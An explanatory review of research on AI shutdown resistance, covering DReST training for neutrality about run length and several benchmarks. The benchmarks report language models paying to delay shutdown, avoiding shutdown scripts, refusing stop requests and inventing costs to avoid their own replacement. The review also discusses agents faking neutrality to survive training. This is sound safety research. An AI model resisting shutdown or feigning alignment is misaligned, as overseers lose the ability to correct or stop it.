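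In the main gridworld, shutdown comes after 4 timesteps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in the shorter run and 3 in the longer one. The experimenters trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each over 2,048 series of 64 runs.

The agents with the ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. Their average Neutrality score, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the trajectory lengths, was 0.199. With two lengths, that is a split of about 97 to 3. The DReST agents scored 0.9945, a split of about 54 to 46, and collected 90% of the coins available at their chosen length, compared with 94% for the other agents.

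The score doesn't show which length an agent favours. If the agent chose the longer one 54% of the time, the chance of early shutdown would fall by about 3 percentage points over the 400 free choices described earlier, compared with 40 points if it always chose to delay.

Larger tilts can arise when trainers misjudge *m*. To test this, Thornley and colleagues left *m* out of the formula and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, while keeping the coin at the other length at 1. The Neutrality score stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10, but at a score of 0.5 the agent still chooses one length 89% of the time. With λ at 0.9, each earlier choice of a length reduces its reward by 10%, so a length with ten times the reward remains the better choice until the agent has picked it about 22 times more often than the other. With λ at 0.5, the advantage disappears after only about 3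 extra choices, so trainers who are unsure of *m* can use a lower λ.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with a moderate tilt toward longer trajectories would still not give anything up to get one. Doing so, they argue, would be as odd as choosing to let an ice-cream seller's wheel decide what you get and then bribing the seller to influence the result.

The comparison works if the agent doesn't care about the result. But an agent may also choose unevenly because it slightly values longer runs and its choices are noisy. Such an agent never decided to leave the matter to chance, and by its own values, giving up a little for a longer run may be worthwhile. To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to test whether agents will give something up for a longer run.

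### From one gridworld to many

Cullen and colleagues first tested whether DReST works for neural networks in unfamiliar surroundings. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train agents in 976 gridworlds, and tested them in 200 with new layouts.

| Agent | Neutrality score | Share of available coins collected |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 67% |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 74% |
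| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 64% |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 74% |

The DReST agents collected more coins than the others, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training gridworlds. But their choices were much less even than those of the earlier agents, which had been tested in the same gridworlds they trained in. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21 if the agent leans equally in every gridworld. It could also come from even choices in most gridworlds and very uneven ones in the rest. In that case, the average lean wouldn't reliably predict what the agent would do in a particular gridworld.

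### Paying to delay shutdown

The April 2026 version of the paper also tested a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to make a longer run more likely. Influencing the overseer raised the model's expected reward but lowered its reward at each length. Models trained with an ordinary reward chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for models trained with DReST. A model that answered at random would choose it about half the time, so this result doesn't show that the DReST model was avoiding the lower reward at each length.

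A revised version in June used a better test and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experimenters trained both models on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option at both a short and a long length. Before training, Qwen gave the longer options an average probability of 0.995, and Llama gave them 0.789. After training, the averages were 0.487 and 0.502, and both models almost always picked the good option at the length they chose.

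In each of the main test's 500 new prompts, the model could either leave the shutdown probabilities alone or pay to move probability from shorter runs to longer ones. "Influencing shutdown" in the results therefore always means delaying it. The test didn't measure whether the models would pay to hasten shutdown, which would also violate Neutrality.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
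|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

More randomness can't explain this, because Llama began below 0.5 and moved further from it, while Qwen began above 0.5 and ended well below it. Training on choices between definite trajectories made both models less willing to pay in choices between lotteries, as Thornley's theory predicts.

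The models gave up points, which lowered their score at every length but always raised their *expected* score, because longer runs scored more. By the threshold rule, a model that cared only about points would make this trade even with no length premium. The test therefore detects failures of neutrality, but it can't show whether a model values longer runs for their own sake. Averages over 500 prompts also don't show how many points a model would have to lose before it stopped making the trade.

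A 30% chance of accepting a lower score may not reflect a preference, since noisy choices alone can produce that figure. Neutrality also doesn't easily explain some of Llama's refusals. In a control test where delaying shutdown raised the score at every length, Llama was still reluctant to delay it, while Qwen favoured delaying it, as a neutral agent should. Llama seems to have learned a broader aversion to influencing shutdown, which may help with safety but isn't what DReST is supposed to teach.

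The October update, in which all four DReST-trained models still paid in most of their answers, makes the June figures look optimistic.

### Why the two measures differ

In the June test, DReST only halved the problem by the measure in the first row of the table, but almost solved it by the measure in the second. Both results are correct, since the two rows measure different things.

After training, Qwen pays to delay shutdown on about 3 of the 500 prompts if its operator always takes the most likely answer, and on about 150 if the operator draws an answer at random according to the probabilities Qwen gives each one.

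The difference grows when an agent has many chances. Suppose it has ten, each like a prompt drawn at random from the test, and chooses independently each time.

| Model | Chance of paying at least once in ten, drawing at random | Chance of paying at least once in ten, taking the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Qwen after training | 97% | 6% |
| Llama before training | 99.6% | 99.9% |
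| Llama after training | 92% | 0% |

With random draws, training lowers the chance that Qwen tries to resist shutdown at least once in ten draws from near certainty to 97%. That chance matters most when one attempt is enough, as with disabling an off-switch. If each attempt only slightly influences an overseer, the average number of attempts matters more, and training reduces it from about six in ten draws to three.

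Operators can also choose something in between by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that makes likely answers even likelier when reduced. At a temperature of 0.5, an answer with a probability of 30% against a single alternative falls to about 16%. Over ten such choices, the chance of the model giving that answer at least once is about 81%.

### Whether an agent would fake neutrality

Tests like these are of little use if an agent behaves neutrally only during training or testing. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley argues that DReST gives agents no reason to do this.

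The training would have two stages. Trainers would first teach the agent to satisfy POST, starting at the very beginning of reinforcement learning, when it is probably too simple to deceive anyone. They would then penalise it for paying to shift probability between lengths. If the first stage works, the agent doesn't prefer any longer trajectory to any shorter one. Thornley reasons that it therefore has no incentive

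- to make longer trajectories more likely;
- to prevent shutdown once people have put it to use;
- to protect its ability to prevent shutdown later;
- to avoid training that would take this ability away;
- to pretend that such training has already worked.

Thornley thinks other kinds of safety training lack this protection. Trainers who want a fully aligned agent will teach it, for example, to prefer a long trajectory in which it makes money responsibly over an early shutdown. If this preference for some longer trajectories generalises badly, it could give the agent a reason to resist shutdown and to hide this from its trainers.

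Suppose a slight preference forms before the second stage, giving the agent a length premium of 0.01 paperclips. The first step of the argument then fails, and whether the others hold depends on how many paperclips the agent would have to give up. If the agent expects one later chance to reduce the probability of early shutdown by 0.8, it will pretend only if it gives up less than 0.008 paperclips by doing so.

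The agent may not need to pretend, however. Suppose the trainers offer it a longer run in exchange for a tenth of a paperclip and penalise it for accepting. It refuses, because the longer run isn't worth that much to it. The trainers then have nothing to correct, so the premium survives. An agent would have to lie to pass such training only if its premium were large. To find a slight premium, the trainers would have to offer the longer run for less than a hundredth of a paperclip.

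A premium on each extra timestep gives the agent more reason to deceive. At 0.001 paperclips per step, a million extra steps after training are worth 1,000 paperclips to an agent that doesn't discount the future, which could easily justify faking neutrality. But this requires the agent to care about what happens after training, not just how long its present training run lasts.

The order of training matters too. When Cullen and colleagues began DReST training, Qwen was already choosing the longer options almost every time, probably because they offered more points. That is a preference for some longer trajectories, which Thornley's first stage is supposed to prevent. Developers who apply DReST to a finished language model will usually be in the same position, so they can't rely on the argument that the agent never had a reason to deceive them.

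### Greenblatt's doubts about generalisation

Greenblatt raised a related worry in the comments on *The Shutdown Problem*. An agent might learn the right preferences early, then acquire different ones in later training and hide them. Learning neutrality first would not protect against this.

Greenblatt mainly doubted that a lesson learned in toy environments would carry over to the real world. He argued that if trainers could achieve that much generalisation, they could use it to make agents reliably honest, which would solve the safety problem more directly. He also thought neutrality would be unnatural for an AI to learn. A neutral agent has to consider how each option would turn out at every possible shutdown time, including times so unlikely that nothing like them comes up in training.

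Thornley replied that a capable agent will keep track of how long it stays operational anyway. To satisfy POST, it only has to compare how long each option would keep it operational and choose at random when the lengths differ. Honesty is harder to train, because a system rewarded for true answers might instead learn to say what its trainers believe. The trainers can't correct this, since they can't tell which of their own beliefs are false. But they can always see how long a run lasted, so if an agent learns the wrong rule about length, they can train it on the cases where it fails.

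Greenblatt wasn't persuaded. He asked what would happen once an AI could seize vast power and people no longer understood what was going on. He also pointed out that DReST relies on replaying the same situation many times, which may be possible only in a laboratory.

The June results partly support each side. The models' tendency to choose evenly between earlier and later shutdown carried over almost perfectly to new kinds of task, which supports Thornley's view that the rule is easy to learn. Their refusal to give up score to influence when shutdown happens carried over only partly, although the test still consisted of short written choices about scores and shutdown times. Going from those prompts to running a company's servers as an agent is a far larger change.

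### How often other models resist shutdown

No developer of a leading commercial model has disclosed training it to be neutral in Thornley's sense, but several groups have tested whether these models resist shutdown. Most of the tests measure how often a model resists, not what it would give up to do so.

In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown script. Resisting helped them finish their maths problems and required little more than a few extra commands and, in some versions, disobedience. The high rates of resistance therefore don't show how much the models would have given up to keep running. Thorstad adds that the experiment covers a single task in which no significant harm was at stake.

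Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) built a similar environment for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and applied a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs with no advance warning, and in 84% when the instructions told it that a shutdown might come and to allow it. When they also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. In the earlier runs, its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, which may explain why it hesitated.

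After a thousand runs without a failure, the true rate of resistance in that setting is unlikely to be above about 0.3%. But the result depends on the wording of the instructions. When the DeepMind researchers tried the clarified instructions from Schlatter's team in their own environment, some resistance remained.

In another test, the researchers asked the models to shut down only after they had submitted their answers, so staying on no longer helped with the task. This comes close to isolating a preference for longer trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. They could still have had a slight preference that was too weak to outweigh the effort of resisting and the instruction to stop. The researchers say that their results are compatible with a mild preference for self-preservation, and that this environment is too noisy to measure one.

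A reader of the post objected that a model may still work out that staying on helps it, but give more weight to instructions for now. The reader expected such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replied that seeing that shutdown will interrupt a particular task is enough to explain the results, and that a model can see this without any general tendency to preserve itself. On either view, resisting mainly gave the models a chance to finish their work.

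### A newer test on recent models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven newer models in October 2026. They took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer work, inserted a shutdown request partway through, and gave each model the conversation up to that point. The model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse or carry on working. It could also check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator.

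In 63,000 tests, models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file or database the model had to read.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
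|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check who was asking, and it almost never fell for a fake request. Its frequent failures to stop in the middle column therefore look more like caution about unverified orders than a preference for continuing to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to stop but was easy to fool.

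Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of them came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed the request was genuine. In one such case elsewhere in the tests, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown, then asked to delay it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

Other results also suggest that models were trying to finish their work. In all three settings, they were most likely to stop when told that the task had been cancelled. A model that valued running longer for its own sake would have had just as much reason to continue after a cancellation. On the first set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of failing to stop rose from 1.6% early in the recordings to 6.1% near the end, when there was little left to finish. Terminal-Bench 2 showed no such rise, and Qwen's rate there fell from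 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it became less suspicious of the request.

Biyani and colleagues didn't ask the models to give anything up to continue. Most of the models instead had to give something up to stop, because stopping left a task unfinished. A failure rate of 1% could come from a model that would, in rare situations, sacrifice a great deal to continue, or from one that occasionally misreads a message.

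### What models give up to avoid shutdown

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tested whether eight models would give up a point in a game to avoid shutdown. The model picks 1, 2 or 3, earns that many points, and has the goal of earning as many as possible. If it picks 3, it also undergoes a shutdown with a severity from 0 to 10, where 0 means no shutdown. If it picks 2, it avoids the shutdown but earns one point less. The researchers asked each model 50 times at each severity and estimated the severity at which it would give up the extra point half the time.

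Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that threshold at a severity of about 0.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 3. GPT-5 never reached it, and the fitted curve implies that GPT-5 still took the third point about two-thirds of the time at the highest severity. Claude Opus 4.1 didn't change its answers as the severity rose.

GPT-4o's curve implies that it gave up the point about nine times in ten even when the severity was 0, so it was probably reacting to the mention of shutdown. None of the eight models showed the smooth or clean switch that Mikaelson and colleagues require before they call a response to shutdown a coherent preference.

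A model might also avoid shutdown to earn points in later rounds. To test this, the researchers repeated the game and told the models it was the final round. The results followed no consistent pattern and didn't match what we would expect if the models were simply planning for future points.

Avoiding shutdown in this game always means giving up one point, so the game shows only whether avoiding a given shutdown is worth more than one point to the model. One model might value it at 0.9 points and another at 0.01, and both would always pick 3. A slight preference would therefore not show up in the results, even if it could decide every choice where avoiding shutdown meant giving up no points.

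Another way to look for a bias is to keep the costs of an upgrade fixed and change the model's role. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model decides whether to approve a software upgrade, first as the system in use and then as its proposed replacement. The benchmark counts it as self-preservation bias if the model invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. This could reveal a preference that a model denies having, but not how much the model would sacrifice for it.

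Experimenters could measure how much a model values a longer run by letting it give up points for the same delay in shutdown, and varying the number of points required. Suppose accepting raises the probability of a longer run by 0.8, and the model accepts half the time when it must give up 0.4 points. The longer run is then worth about 0.5 points to it. If the model can't earn anything in the extra time, that entire value is length premium. To detect a slight premium, experimenters would have to lower the requirement to a thousandth of a point or less, and they should also offer the delay for no points.

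Cullen and colleagues' June controls included 200 prompts in which delaying shutdown didn't lower the score at any length. After DReST training, Qwen was close to evenly split on whether to delay, and Llama tended not to. Neither behaved like an agent that runs longer whenever it can do so without lowering its score.

That result depends on how the operator samples the model's answers. Always taking the most likely answer nearly eliminated delays that required a sacrifice in the main test, but it would also remove the randomness that keeps the model's choices harmless when delay requires no sacrifice. A model that gives the delaying option a probability of 51% would then choose it every time.
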